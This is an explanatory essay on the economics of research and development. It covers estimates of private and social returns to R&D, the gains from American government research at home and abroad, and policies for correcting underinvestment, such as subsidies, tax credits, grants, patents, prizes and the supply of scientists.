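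A licence doesn't reduce the gain to society, but it moves part of it to the inventor. As a rough calculation, suppose that licences return a fifth of the spillovers in the 2019 study to the firms that did the research, and that the study missed these payments. The private return would rise from 13.6 to about 24 per cent, and the ratio of social to private return would fall from 4.2 to 2.4. Firms would still do too little research, but the gap between the two returns would be much smaller.

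### Gains that listed firms do not show

These studies measure what other companies gain, so they miss most of what households gain. If a drug adds years to a patient's life, they count only what firms earn from it. The consultancy Frontier Economics reviewed such estimates, noted that they leave out effects on health, wellbeing and the environment, and concluded that they almost certainly understate the full social return. This is very plausible for medicine, but less certain in general, because research can also lead to new kinds of pollution or weapons.

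The pools also include only companies listed in the United States. If a Japanese manufacturer learns from an American laboratory, its gain is not counted in the social return unless it is listed in the United States too. American firms also learn from Japanese research. When research in a field grows in both countries at the same time, some of what American firms learned from Japan may be mistaken for a spillover from other American firms. Lucking and colleagues suggest extending the work to Europe, Japan and China, where the returns may well be different.

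Benefits to much later research are the hardest to detect in this kind of data. The regressions relate a firm's results to the research that others had accumulated by the year before, and they remove changes common to all firms in a given year. If a discovery in basic physics slowly makes every industry more productive over several decades, the regressions will remove most of its effect. Nelson had expected basic research to be useful in distant fields, and a method that looks for spillovers between firms with similar patents is likely to miss many of those benefits.

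## What does a whole economy get back from research?

Studies of listed firms capture only part of the benefits of research. Jones and Summers (2022), in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, start instead from the growth of the whole economy. If research causes that growth, its benefits show up in national income whichever industry receives them. Total research spending includes failed and duplicated projects, and any business that one firm takes from another cancels out in national income.

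### A year without research

Suppose a country stopped all research for one year and then resumed the same projects. It would save a year's research spending but reach every later level of income a year late. In the United States, research has cost about 2.7 per cent of output, and income per person has grown by about 1.8 per cent a year. With these figures, the country would save 2.7 per cent of one year's output and lose 1.8 per cent of its income every year afterwards. At a discount rate of 5 per cent (the yearly rate at which future gains count for less), that permanent loss is worth 36 per cent of a year's output (1.8/0.05). Each dollar of research is then worth about $13 (36/2.7).

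In symbols, if research causes growth at the rate g and costs a share s of output, and the discount rate is r,

value of $1 of research = g / (rs).

(Later losses are larger because income grows, but the country also postpones all its later research spending, and these two corrections cancel exactly.) The British government's discount rate of 3.5 per cent would give $19, and the 7 per cent used in the United States would give $9.50. The social return as a yearly rate is g/s, or 67 per cent.

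This version assumes that research pays off at once, needs no other investment and causes all growth in income per person. Jones and Summers relaxed these assumptions one at a time.

| Change to the calculation | Value of $1 of research |
|---|---|
| None | $13.3 |
| Benefits start after 10 years | $8.1 |
| Benefits start after 20 years | $4.9 |
| A third of growth credited to capital | $8.9 |
| Net private investment added to the cost | $5.3 |
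| All investment that raises capital per worker added to the cost | $4.0 |
| Venture capital added to the cost | $12.0 |
| Longer lives counted as income | $15.8 to $31.9 |

Ten years is a cautious figure for the delay. Most American research spending goes to developing particular products, which takes about three years to pay off, while basic research may take 20. The weighted average is about six and a half years, which gives a return of $9.6. Jones and Summers also discounted the delay more heavily than the rest of the calculation. With a discount rate of 5 per cent throughout, a 20-year delay would give a return of $7.0.

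Counting investment in equipment makes a bigger difference. A better chip design is useful only once somebody has built the chips and put them into machines, so the machines are arguably part of the cost. American capital is worth about 3.5 times yearly output, so for capital per worker to grow by 1.8 per cent a year, the country has to invest 6.3 per cent of output. This raises the total cost from 2.7 to 9.0 per cent of output, and the return is then $4 for each dollar spent on research and equipment together.

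Some growth may need neither. Workers at a Swedish ironworks became more productive for years without any formal investment. If half of all growth came about this way, every figure in the table would halve, apart from the separate value of longer lives, and the lowest would be $2.

Counting health gains raises the estimated return, because national income leaves out the value of living longer. If good health makes up a quarter of a broader measure of income and grows by 1 per cent a year, a dollar of research is worth $15.8. If health makes up half of it and grows by 2.5 per cent, the figure is $31.9. Jones and Summers call these estimates especially speculative, since they depend on putting a price on life and on crediting research with all of the improvement in health.

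They conclude that it is hard to get the average return below $4. But they assume that research causes growth, and their calculation cannot test this. If Comin were right that research explains only a tenth of productivity growth, the $13 return would fall to $1.30. Some American growth also comes from foreign research, whose cost is not in the 2.7 per cent. The calculation is more convincing as an estimate of how much growth research has to cause to pay for itself, which in the simple version is only about 8 per cent.

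### The return on the next dollar

The $13 is an average over all research. A government considering spending more needs to know the marginal return, which is the return on the next dollar. This could be much lower if the extra researchers mostly duplicate what others are doing.

In Romer's 1990 model, Jones and Summers find that the two are equal, because each additional researcher adds the same amount to growth. For the general knowledge production function, dA/dt = δ R^λ A^φ, their results follow the formula

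marginal value = average value × λ / [1 + (λ − φ)g/r].

They assume that research effort grows by 2 per cent a year. Ideas grow at λ/(1−φ) times that rate, so choosing φ also determines λ.

| φ | Implied λ | Value of the next $1 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.75 | 1.58 | $11.4 |
| −0.25 | 1.13 | $10.0 |
| 0 | 0.90 | $9.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | $6.1 |
| 0.75 | 0.23 | $3.7 |

The first two rows are hard to believe, because duplication should keep λ from rising above 1. Data on American research from Bloom, Jones and colleagues imply a φ of −2.1 when λ is 1, because research effort has grown much faster than 2 per cent a year. With those values, the formula gives about $6.3. If we also credit a third of growth to capital and allow for a delay of six and a half years, the figure falls to about $3. This rough calculation still assumes that the rest of growth comes from research.

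Jones and Summers also argue that the next project may be nearly as good as the average one because funders are bad at telling good projects from bad ones. At one prominent venture capital firm, the partners' first scores for start-ups were almost unrelated to how well the investments later did. If funders can't pick the best projects first, those left over should not be much worse. However, two equally good projects may still lead to the same discovery, so this argument does not remove the problem of duplication.

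### From a rate of return to an amount

Studies of firms and industries estimate the return on additional research directly, but many treat research as another form of capital, like machinery, and leave out duplicated work and the effect of today's ideas on later research. In *Measuring the Social Return to R&D*, Jones and Williams (1998) worked out what such studies measure if the economy behaves as a growth model describes.

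Suppose that society consumes one dollar less this year and spends it on research. Next year it does just enough less research to bring the stock of ideas back to its old path, and it consumes everything it has gained. The extra consumption, beyond the original dollar, is the social return. In the working paper, Jones and Williams (1997) derived the formula

social return = λv g_A / s + φg_A + (g_Y − g_A).

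As in their later model, v measures how much ideas add to output, and g_A and g_Y are the growth rates of ideas and output. The first term is the additional output from the new ideas. The second is their effect on later research, and the third is the change in the cost of producing an idea.

A regression of productivity growth on research spending estimates roughly the first term. On a balanced growth path, the other two terms add up to (1 − λ)g_Y, which is at least zero if λ is at most 1. The estimates are therefore too low, if anything. Creative destruction does not change this, because it affects who profits from an idea, not how much the economy can produce.

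The formula can also be used to estimate how far to increase spending. Jones and Williams took 30 per cent as a cautious estimate of the social return and 7 per cent as the return on ordinary capital. In a semi-endogenous model, more research does not change long-run growth, so the first term falls in inverse proportion to the research share, s. Research would have to rise to about 30/7, or 4.3, times its current level before its return fell to 7 per cent. In the working paper, Jones and Williams put the best amount at more than four times actual spending, but in the published article they gave a more careful estimate of "at least two to four times".

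The later calibration by Jones and Williams gives much the same figure for the best amount of research. When λ is 0.5, it is 11.1 per cent of output, about five times the 2.2 per cent that American industry recorded. This is only 1.67 times what the market does in their model, because that market already spends 6.6 per cent. The size of the shortfall therefore depends on how much research the official figures miss. If firms spend three times as much as they report, the same growth has cost three times as much, and the return is lower too.

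### Following research budgets for 15 years

Jones and Williams studied applied research by firms. The best evidence on government research comes from Fieldhouse and Mertens in *The Returns to Government R&D* (*American Economic Review*, November 2026). They studied what happened to American productivity after Congress changed research budgets.

The difficulty is that Congress may change research budgets because of the economy. In 2009, for instance, it gave more money to medical research as part of a package to fight the recession. Fieldhouse and Mertens therefore went through the budgets of the five main research agencies from 1947 to 2019: the Defense and Energy departments, NASA, the National Institutes of Health and the National Science Foundation. They picked out 257 large changes and used budget documents, congressional reports and newspapers to find the reason for each. They set aside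 46 that were made in response to short-run economic conditions. Most of the others had aims such as landing on the moon, curing cancer or catching up with Soviet missiles.

Productivity hardly changed for several years after an increase in non-defence research, then rose slowly, with a clear effect after eight to 15 years. When the stock of government research was 1 per cent larger at its peak, TFP in business ended up about 0.2 per cent higher. Much of the delay was the time it took to spend the money, since the research stock itself took eight to ten years to peak. Other measures moved in a plausible order, with the number of researchers rising within a few years, and valuable patents and new science and engineering doctorates increasing before most of the productivity gain.

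Some of this gain came from the extra schools, roads and power systems that state and local governments built after the increases. Fieldhouse and Mertens subtracted the likely effect of this infrastructure, which left a gain of about 0.11 per cent for each 1 per cent increase in the research stock. The stock was worth about 6 per cent of yearly output, so an extra dollar in it added roughly 0.11/0.06, or $1.80, to output each year. Their estimates of this return range from 140 to 210 per cent a year. These figures are before depreciation, which the official statistics assume takes about 16 per cent off the stock's value each year. The Congressional Budget Office puts the return on public infrastructure at 12.4 per cent, also before depreciation.

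By this estimate, government research accounts for about a fifth of the growth in business productivity since the Second World War. It contributed about 0.5 percentage points a year between 1947 and 1969, when TFP grew by 2 per cent a year, and about half as much over the next two decades. Slower growth in government research would explain up to a quarter of the productivity slowdown after the 1960s.

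The results for defence research are inconclusive. The estimated effects on productivity range from negative to positive, depending on the method, and none can be distinguished from zero. Secrecy may keep the knowledge from spreading, and defence agencies spend more on developing products and less on basic research. The benefits may also take longer than 15 years to appear. But in a comparison of rich countries, Enrico Moretti, Claudia Steinwender and John Van Reenen found that defence research raised productivity growth, so it would be wrong to conclude that defence research has no spillovers.

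The non-defence result depends heavily on a few years around 1960, when Congress put large sums into the space race. Without NASA's budgets, the estimated return is still about 160 per cent, but the range of uncertainty runs from 62 to 401 per cent. Fieldhouse and Mertens also tried leaving out five years at a time, and the result became much weaker when those years covered the late 1950s and early 1960s. The 74 years of data contain fewer than five separate 15-year periods, which limits what they can reveal about effects that take 15 years.

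Fieldhouse and Mertens got nearly the same answer when they used all 257 budget changes, so any mistakes in classifying the changes mattered little. A harder problem is that Congress may have spent more when science was about to produce good results anyway. They allowed for this by taking account of earlier productivity, existing research and the share prices of high-technology firms, which should rise when investors expect new inventions. These precautions are sensible but cannot rule the problem out. Civilian government research seems likely to have paid off very well, but the estimate of a 170 per cent return is much less certain than the conclusion that the return was higher than that on roads.

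### Why the estimates are so far apart

| Study | Research covered | Social return per year | Average or next dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Williams, from industry studies | Firms | 30% or more | Next |
| Lucking and colleagues | Listed American firms | 58% | Next |
| Jones and Summers | All American research | 67%, or 11% with a 20-year delay | Average |
| Fieldhouse and Mertens | American government, non-defence | 140–210% | Next |

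Some of the spread is probably real. Basic research receives about 34% of federal spending on non-defence research, compared with 6% of research spending by businesses and other private funders. Basic research should have larger spillovers, as Nelson argued in 1959.

The yearly rates also exaggerate the differences. Jones and Summers assume that a discovery raises output permanently, whereas Fieldhouse and Mertens assume that research loses 16 per cent of its value each year. At a discount rate of 7 per cent, the first method values a dollar of research at 0.67/0.07, or about $9.50. The second values it at 1.71/(0.07 + 0.16), or about $7.40, although its yearly return is two and a half times as high.

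Fieldhouse and Mertens tried to reconcile the figures. If all research returns 67 per cent, non-defence government research returns 171 per cent and defence research returns nothing, private research must return about 56 per cent, very close to the 55 per cent that Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen found for listed firms. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the 67 per cent is an average and the two government figures are for additional research. With φ at 0.5, Jones and Summers put the yearly return on additional research at 30 per cent. Replacing 67 per cent with 30 would give private research a negative return, which contradicts the studies of firms.

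### Gains in other countries

All these figures count only American gains. *The Effects of U.S. Public R&D on Global Growth* (De Souza, Fieldhouse and colleagues, 2026) uses the same budget changes to examine productivity in 69 other economies between 1980 and 2019. It leaves out oil states, former Soviet-bloc countries and countries whose economies had collapsed, because their productivity figures reflect much besides technology.

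Foreign productivity rose gradually after an increase in American research budgets equal to 1 per cent of the federal research stock, and was about 1 per cent higher after 12 years. The 0.2 per cent for the United States is not comparable, because it is measured against the eventual rise in the stock rather than the initial change in the budget. Non-defence research had a larger and more lasting effect than defence research.

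Most of the gain went to countries outside the OECD, a group of mainly rich countries. Productivity in the non-member countries rose by about 1.8 per cent at its peak, compared with about 0.5 per cent in longstanding OECD members, where the effect later faded. Within the OECD, countries that did less research of their own gained more from American non-defence research.

This is some evidence against the idea that a country needs its own laboratories to learn from others, at least as an explanation of these gains. De Souza and colleagues think that poorer countries benefit by importing better machines, medicines and farm technology, and by skipping older technology, as when people bought mobile phones in places that had few landlines. Their data fit these explanations but do not test them directly.

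To estimate the American share, they weighted each group's gains by the size of its economy and added them up over 15 years, again discounting at 7 per cent. The world's gains were 1.8 to 2.2 times the American gains, depending on the year they used for the weights, so the United States received between 45 and 57 per cent of the world's gains. They consider this an upper limit, partly because the calculation leaves out many countries. It also uses a measure of American productivity that gives larger effects than the one available for other countries. With the same measure for every country, the American share would be 30 to 42 per cent.

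The foreign results are less certain than a sample of 69 countries might suggest. All 69 experienced the same American budget changes, so if something else raised productivity around the world a decade after a large increase, it could be mistaken for an effect of that increase in every country. De Souza and colleagues acknowledge that their margins of error do not allow for such shared events. Dropping any single country makes little difference to the results, but a shared event would still affect the countries that remain. I would therefore treat "about half" as a rough guide.

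### When each country decides alone

Suppose a research programme costs $100 million and would bring the world $160 million in benefits, half of them in the United States. If Congress considers only the American gain of $80 million, it will turn the programme down, and the world will miss out on a net gain of $60 million. Similarly, a subsidy that raises research by American firms to the best level for the United States would still leave too little for the world as a whole. If returns fall in proportion to spending, as in the calculation by Jones and Williams, the best amount of research for the world is about twice the best amount for the United States alone.

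However, the case for more American research does not currently depend on gains to other countries. If Fieldhouse and Mertens are even roughly right, the United States spends too little on civilian research for its own good. The problem is probably worse for small countries, because more of the people who can use their discoveries live abroad and because these countries can use foreign discoveries without paying for them.

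In 23 OECD countries, the total research stock rose after increases in American research budgets, mostly because firms and universities did more. Rich countries therefore do not seem to have cut their own spending in response. This suggests that countries which agreed to expand research together would not simply replace one another's work. De Souza and colleagues point to the European physics laboratory CERN and the Human Genome Project as possible models. But the countries that gain most from American research do little advanced research themselves, so they have less to offer in return. An agreement among the main research countries would leave many of these beneficiaries out.

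## Which policies can correct underinvestment?

When others receive part of the benefit of a firm's research, a government can encourage the firm to do more by paying part of the cost through grants or the tax system. It can also fund university research, give inventors stronger rights or increase the number of scientists. The gap between private and social returns gives a first estimate of how much the government should pay.

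### The corrective subsidy

A firm will keep adding research as long as another dollar of it is worth at least what the firm has to pay. If the government pays part of the cost, the firm stops where, for the last dollar of research,

value to the firm = 1 − subsidy rate.

Society does best if the firm stops where the last dollar of research is worth exactly the dollar it costs, so that

value to society = 1.

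Dividing the first equation by the second gives the corrective subsidy,

subsidy rate = 1 − private return / social return.

Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen estimated a private return of 20.7 per cent and a social return of 55.0 per cent for American firms, which implies a subsidy of 62 per cent. Okumura estimates that the social return is 6.24 times the private return, which implies a subsidy of 84 per cent. Any tax credits and grants that firms already receive count towards these totals.

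The formula assumes that a dollar of research costs society one dollar. If it costs more, we multiply the ratio of private to social return by that cost. With Okumura's figure of $1.20, the 84 per cent subsidy falls to 81 per cent. The higher cost matters much more if firms learn nothing from each other. Without spillovers, the formula gives a negative subsidy, or tax, for the firms that do 80 per cent of the research in Okumura's model.

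A large subsidy would also change the returns used in the formula. With a 62 per cent subsidy, a firm that used to stop investing at a private return of 20.7 per cent would continue until the return fell to 7.8 per cent. This is the right amount of research only if the social return has by then fallen from 55.0 to 20.7 per cent. The subsidy is too high if duplication has pushed the social return down to 15 per cent, and too low if it is still 30 per cent. Economists have measured returns only near current spending, so the formula is a better guide to whether support should rise than to how far.

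A full growth model can calculate how the returns change as research expands. In the model by Jones and Williams, firms' research is inversely proportional to the share of the cost they pay, so a 50 per cent subsidy doubles it. The right subsidy is then one minus the ratio of unsubsidised research to the best amount. In the worked example of Romer's 1990 model, the corrective formula gives a subsidy of 86 per cent at the market's growth rate, but that would raise growth only to 7.9 per cent. Reaching the planner's 9 per cent takes a 94 per cent subsidy, because faster growth raises the interest rate, which lowers a patent's value to its owner but not the design's value to society relative to output.

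| Basis of the calculation | Subsidy rate |
|---|---|
| Returns from Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen | 62% |
| Returns from Lucking and colleagues | 76% |
| Okumura's ratio, with a social cost of $1.20 | 81% |
| Jones and Williams's growth model, much duplication (λ = 0.25) | About zero |
| Jones and Williams's growth model, λ = 0.5 | 40% |
| Jones and Williams's growth model, no duplication (λ = 1) | 61% |
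| Worked example of Romer's model | 94% |

Actual support is lower than most of these rates. *A Toolkit of Policies to Promote Innovation* (Bloom, Van Reenen and Williams, 2019) cites figures from 2018 in which the US federal tax credit reduced the cost of research by about 5 per cent. Tax incentives reduced it by more than 30 per cent in the most generous countries, including France, Portugal and Chile. Some firms also receive grants. Unless duplication is severe, the US government could raise its support substantially before the differences between the estimates mattered.

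### Tax credits

Firms can normally subtract their costs from their taxable profit, so at a tax rate of 20 per cent, a dollar spent on research saves 20 cents in tax. If the government lets the firm subtract $1.50 instead, the saving rises to 30 cents. A tax credit has a similar effect but reduces the tax bill directly. In either case, firms choose the projects, and officials only have to check that the spending was on research.

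Firms respond to these incentives. Bloom, Van Reenen and Williams conclude from many studies that a 10 per cent fall in the cost of research leads to at least 10 per cent more research in the long run. But more spending on research does not necessarily mean more inventions. *Do Tax Incentives for Research Increase Firm Innovation?* (Dechezleprêtre, Einiö and colleagues, 2022) tested whether tax relief increased both in Britain, where small and medium-sized firms get more generous relief than large ones.

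In 2008 the British government doubled the size limits for its more generous research tax scheme, raising the limit on assets from €43 million to €86 million. For every £100 spent on research, a firm in this scheme could now subtract £175 from its taxable profit, compared with £130 for a large firm. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues compared firms whose assets in 2007 were just below the new limit with firms just above it. The two groups patented at similar rates before the reform, and no other government programme used this limit.

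After the reform, firms just below the limit filed about 0.05 more patents a year than those just above it, an increase of about 76 per cent on the pre-reform average of 0.066. Being below the limit in 2007 raised a firm's chance of qualifying later by only about 35 percentage points, so the effect on firms that got the extra relief was nearly three times as large. A 1 per cent fall in the cost of research led to about 4 per cent more research and patents, while most studies find an increase of 1 to 2 per cent.

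This is probably because many of these firms were short of money. The effect appeared only in industries where firms hold little cash, and the scheme also made payments to firms that had no profit to tax. Large corporations do most of the research in the economy and can usually finance it themselves, so one should not expect the same response from them.

Other firms with similar technology also patented more, but only in fields with fewer than about 200 firms, where one firm's research is more likely to have a noticeable effect. The estimated effect on each similar firm was about 40 per cent of the effect on the patents of the firm doing the research, or 22 per cent in another version of the estimate. If this were true for dozens of similar firms, the total spillover would be many times the direct effect. That is hard to believe, so the result is better evidence that spillovers exist than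 of how large they are.

Dechezleprêtre and colleagues also estimated that, between 2006 and 2011, tax relief costing British taxpayers £962 million a year led to £2,250 million of additional research, or about £2.30 for every pound. (The article's text gives a ratio of 1.3, which does not match these amounts.) However, more than two thirds of the relief went to large companies, and the calculation assumes how they responded to it.

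Firms can save tax by relabelling ordinary costs as research, so some of the research they report may not be new. In a Chinese study by Zhao Chen and colleagues, relabelling made up about 30 per cent of the additional research that firms reported after a tax change. Relabelling is a serious problem for studies that look only at spending. The British results are more convincing because relabelling an office's running costs does not produce patents, and firms did not need patents to claim the relief.

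Tax incentives can also move research from one place to another, as happens between American states that offer their own credits. But Bloom, Van Reenen and Williams conclude that credits still substantially raise the total amount of research in the country. They are much more critical of "patent boxes", which tax income from patents at a lower rate. A multinational company can benefit by moving the ownership of its patents to a country with a patent box without moving its laboratories. One study of several European countries found that patent boxes had no effect on invention.

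The US federal tax credit mainly rewards research above a base level, which avoids paying for much of what firms would have done anyway. In the late 2010s it cost about $11 billion a year. The timing of ordinary deductions matters too. From 2022, American firms had to spread the deduction for domestic research over five years. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act of July 2025 let them deduct domestic research costs immediately again, but they still have to spread the deduction for research abroad over 15 years. At a tax rate of 21 per cent and an interest rate of 7 per cent, deducting a cost at once rather than over five years is worth about 3 cents on the dollar, not much less than the credit was worth in 2018.

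### Grants to young companies

A grant programme can favour projects with large spillovers, which a general tax credit cannot easily do. But it may also pay for projects that private investors would have funded anyway. Simply comparing firms that won grants with firms that didn't would not reveal this, since committees try to pick the firms with the best prospects.

Howell (2019) avoids this difficulty in *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy*, a report on grants to small energy companies. The grants came from the Small Business Innovation Research programme, which 11 federal agencies run for firms with fewer than 500 employees. Each competition has an average of 11 applicants and fewer than two winners. Energy Department officials rank the applicants without knowing where the cut-off will be, and a separate office then decides how many will win.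 A firm that just wins should therefore be much like one that just misses, so differences in how they do later are probably due to the grant.

Howell found that a first grant of up to $150,000 raised a firm's patenting, weighted by later citations, by about 250 per cent from an average of 12. It also increased employment by 19 per cent and revenue by 15 per cent. In Howell's 2014 study, *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation*, the grants increased a firm's chance of raising venture capital from 10 to 19 per cent, so they seem to have attracted private money rather than replaced it.

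Winners of the first grant can apply for a second of up to $1 million, which had a much smaller effect. It doubled patenting from an average of 20 and had no detectable effect on jobs or revenue. The first grant produced about ten times as many citation-weighted patents per dollar. One reason may be that firms with other options did not apply for the second. According to Howell's NBER summary of this research, *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, almost 40 per cent of these winners did not apply, and a disproportionate share of those firms had found venture capital.

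Grants also did less for companies that had won before. Each earlier award reduced the effect of a new one on patenting by about 20 per cent, yet seven companies in the data had each applied more than 50 times. Awards to larger companies that frequently win seem to replace private investment.

These results show that grants help young firms that lack money, which is a separate reason for support from the spillover argument. Investors find it hard to judge new technology, and a young firm has few assets to offer a bank as security. Whether the public gains from the extra patents still depends on what others learn from them. This is particularly true for small firms, because in Okumura's model their research is rarely worth its cost without spillovers.

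### Public funding of research

Governments fund most academic research because universities publish results that anyone can use. *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2015) traced grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to later patents by private companies. The NIH's rules for reviewing applications sometimes direct more money to one research area than to another for reasons that have little to do with how promising the areas are. Azoulay and colleagues used these differences to estimate the effect of additional funding. They estimated that another $10 million led to 2.3 more company patents, and their 2019 article raised the figure to 2.7.

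At that rate, a company's patent costs taxpayers about $3.7 million, but patents are only one possible result of the funding. Medical research can also improve treatment without leading to a patent. The finding is most useful as evidence that companies build on publicly funded work.

A grant may raise an individual scientist's output less than one would expect. Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren compared researchers who narrowly won an NIH grant with others who narrowly missed one. The winners published only about one more article over five years, an increase of 7 per cent, probably because many of the others found funding elsewhere. The effect was larger for researchers who depended more on the NIH.

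The source of research funding can also affect how far the knowledge spreads. Howell and four co-authors studied researchers at 22 American universities whose fields lost federal funding. These researchers became twice as likely to appear as inventors on patents, but they published less and were only about half as likely to start a high-technology company. This was partly because private funders replaced some of the federal money, and companies that pay for research usually want to control the results. Private funding therefore does not fully substitute for an equal amount of public funding, even if it pays for the same number of experiments.

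Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2025), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, found that public funding increased private research, although a firm might spend less of its own money if the government pays. They used data on industries in OECD countries and on individual French firms. They relied on changes in defence research, which often happen for political or military reasons, to avoid mistaking an industry's good prospects for an effect of government money.

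On average, 10 per cent more government-funded research in an industry or firm led to 5 to 6 per cent more privately funded research. In an industry with $1 billion of public and $2 billion of private research, for example, another $100 million from the government would lead to at least $100 million more in private research. Private research also rose in the same industry in other countries.

A 2019 version put the private response at only 3 per cent, which is still an increase, so the exact figure is uncertain. Private spending may rise because public money pays for laboratories and equipment that firms can then use for their own projects. Public research can also lead to discoveries worth developing further. However, Howell's findings on frequent grant winners suggest that some public programmes do not attract private money.

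### Basic and applied research

If basic research has larger spillovers than applied research, as Nelson argued, a uniform subsidy cannot be right for both. Suppose applied research has a private return of 15 per cent and a social return of 30 per cent, while basic research has a private return of 6 per cent and a social return of 60 per cent. The corrective subsidy is then 50 per cent for applied research and 90 per cent for basic research. A uniform subsidy of 70 per cent would pay for too much applied research and too little basic research. The two may also compete for the same scientists, in which case subsidising one takes people away from the other.

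Akcigit, Hanley and Serrano-Velarde reached a similar conclusion with a growth model fitted to their French data. In their model, a general subsidy for private research supports applied work too much relative to basic work, and skilled workers are poorly allocated. Public spending on basic research brings much larger gains in the model.

Konrad (2025), in *Basically Trapped*, models firms that do basic research alongside two kinds of applied firm, one more innovative than the other. Basic research makes everyone else's research more productive until the new knowledge becomes outdated. Firms in the model do hardly any basic research without a subsidy, and only a large subsidy attracts enough of them for the spillovers to matter. The best outcome requires conditions so favourable to basic research that Konrad thinks governments would have to fund some of it completely.

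The result depends heavily on the model's assumptions. Konrad assumes that a basic research firm innovates less often for the same effort than even the less innovative kind of applied firm, and that it cannot charge others for what they learn from it. Unsurprisingly, firms in the model avoid basic research. Real firms do some, and Konrad cites an estimate that the private sector's share of American basic research is about 22 per cent. The French model is more useful for policy because it starts from what firms actually do.

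The case for favouring basic research is also stronger in some fields than in others. Azoulay and colleagues found that basic and applied NIH grants contributed to private patents about equally often. But patents do not measure everything that later scientists learn from research, so basic research may still have larger benefits in the long run.

Even if basic research deserves a higher subsidy, paying it through the tax system would be difficult. Firms would have a strong reason to describe ordinary product development as basic research, and few tax inspectors could tell the difference. Funding universities and public laboratories is easier to control.

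### Patents and prizes

Patents reward inventors at no cost to the government. Longer or broader patents give inventors more reason to invent but make existing inventions more expensive to use, so how long and broad patents should be depends on how many more inventions the extra protection produces.

This is hard to measure, since nearly every invention in a country comes under the same patent law. Moscona (2026), in *Flowers of Invention*, found an exception in American agriculture. Until 1985, breeders could not get ordinary patents on new crop varieties. Farmers could save seed from a crop like wheat and plant it again, so a breeder might sell a new variety only once. Some other crops, such as maize, already had natural protection because breeders could sell them as hybrids, which farmers cannot reproduce without both parent plants.

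Whether a crop is suitable for hybrids depends mainly on its flowers. Hybrids are difficult to produce when the male and female parts are in the same flower, as in wheat, barley and beans, and easier when they are in separate flowers, as in maize and cucumbers. Breeders of wheat and beans therefore gained much more than breeders of maize when the US patent office unexpectedly allowed patents on plants in 1985.

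Over the next ten years, the number of new varieties of the newly protected crops rose by 119 per cent relative to the others, and their yields rose by 11 per cent. Private research increased, while public research did not change significantly. The patents also encouraged invention in related areas such as farm machinery. The comparison might overstate the effect if breeders had moved from maize to wheat, but most of the change came from an increase in the newly protected crops.

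Farmers had to spend more on seed. To see whether the new varieties were worth the money, Moscona compared counties whose soil and climate suited different crops. Profits and land values rose more in counties suited to the newly protected crops. By a cautious estimate, the change in the law raised the total value of American farmland by 7.5 per cent by 2002. Counties with large farms gained most, and the patents may have helped large farms to grow at the expense of small ones.

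This is strong evidence that patents can increase invention and still leave the average buyer better off. Moscona warns, however, that patents could have very different effects in other countries. They may also work less well where each invention builds on many earlier ones. Several studies have found that patents on existing inventions slowed later research by others, though a study of patents on human genes found no such effect.

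A prize can reward an inventor without restricting use. The invention in the earlier example would lower the cost of a product from $60 to $10, but nobody develops it because that would cost $2,100 and a patent would earn only $2,025. If the government pays the inventor a prize and lets everyone use the method for free, competition lowers the price to $10, and buyers gain $3,250. Any prize between $2,100 and $3,250 makes both the inventor and the public better off, leaving aside the cost of raising the money.

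To offer a prize, the government has to know roughly what the invention is worth, whereas with a patent the buyers decide. It also has to say in advance what counts as success, which is possible for a vaccine against a known disease but not for a discovery that nobody has imagined. Even a clear goal can lead to disputes. In 1714 the British Parliament offered up to £20,000 for a way to determine longitude at sea, and John Harrison, who built a clock that could do it, then argued for years with the judges about the payment. Prizes are therefore most useful for well-defined problems, particularly where a high price would keep many people from using the solution.

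### When money only raises scientists' pay

Most research spending goes on salaries. In 1998 the economist Austan Goolsbee argued that the number of scientists and engineers changes little when their pay rises, so a good part of any subsidy just raises their pay. He calculated that studies that ignored this had overstated the effect of government research spending by as much as 30 to 50 per cent.

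In the extreme case, a country has 100,000 scientists who earn $100,000 each, and nobody else can do research. If the government increases spending on their salaries by 20 per cent, they will earn $120,000 each, and the country will have no more research than before. If instead a 10 per cent rise in pay attracts about 5 per cent more scientists, spending 20 per cent more raises pay by 13 per cent and the number of scientists by only 6 per cent.

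The corrective subsidy also depends on where the additional scientists come from. If one firm can expand its research only by hiring scientists from another, society loses the research they would have done there. The social cost of a dollar of research is then the value of the research it displaces. If research is equally valuable to society in both firms, the formula gives a subsidy of zero, however large the spillovers are.

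Comparisons between firms can easily overstate the national benefit of tax relief. If British firms with generous relief hired scientists from firms without it, they would patent more and the others less, and the difference would look like a gain for the country. Studies of whole economies differ on how much this matters. In a footnote, Bloom, Van Reenen and Williams cite Goolsbee's finding of partial crowding out alongside one of their own studies that found none. The supply of scientists is probably not completely fixed after a few years, because students can change subjects and engineers can move into research. But Goolsbee's argument is a good reason to expect less from a sudden large subsidy than from a gradual one.

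The usual recommendation is that governments increase the number of scientists as well as the demand for them. Van Reenen (2022), in *Innovation and Human Capital Policy*, calls this "a natural place to start". More scientists can do more research, and having more of them also reduces the share of each research budget that goes to salaries.

Training more scientists increases innovation, but slowly. When Italy made it easier to enrol in science and engineering degrees, the extra graduates led to more innovation, especially in chemistry, medicine and information technology, though some took jobs in fields such as finance. Governments could also try to reach talented people who never consider research. American children from the richest 1 per cent of families are ten times as likely to become inventors as children from the poorer half, and differences in ability explain little of this gap.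 Children who grow up around inventors are more likely to become inventors themselves, so mentoring and better schools might help.

Immigration can increase the supply much sooner. Immigrants are 18 per cent of American workers aged 25 or over but hold 28 per cent of the more valuable patents. Jennifer Hunt and Marjolaine Gauthier-Loiselle found that when immigrant graduates' share of a state's population rose by one percentage point, patents per person rose by 9 to 18 per cent. Immigrants may have been moving to states where innovation was about to grow anyway. A study that used visa lotteries to rule this out found smaller effects than earlier work on the same kind of visa. Still, invention declined when the United States restricted immigration from southern and eastern Europe in the 1920s.

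When scientists migrate, the world gains less than the country that receives them, because their home country loses them. The world still gains if they can do better work in their new country.

### Choosing between the policies

Bloom, Van Reenen and Williams compared these policies for a government with limited money and political support. They call their judgements "highly subjective". They use "short run" to mean the next three or four years.

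| Policy | Quality of the evidence | When the benefits arrive | Effect on inequality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research tax credits | High | Short run | Increases it |
| Direct grants | Medium | Medium run | Increases it |
| Skilled immigration | High | Short to medium run | Reduces it |
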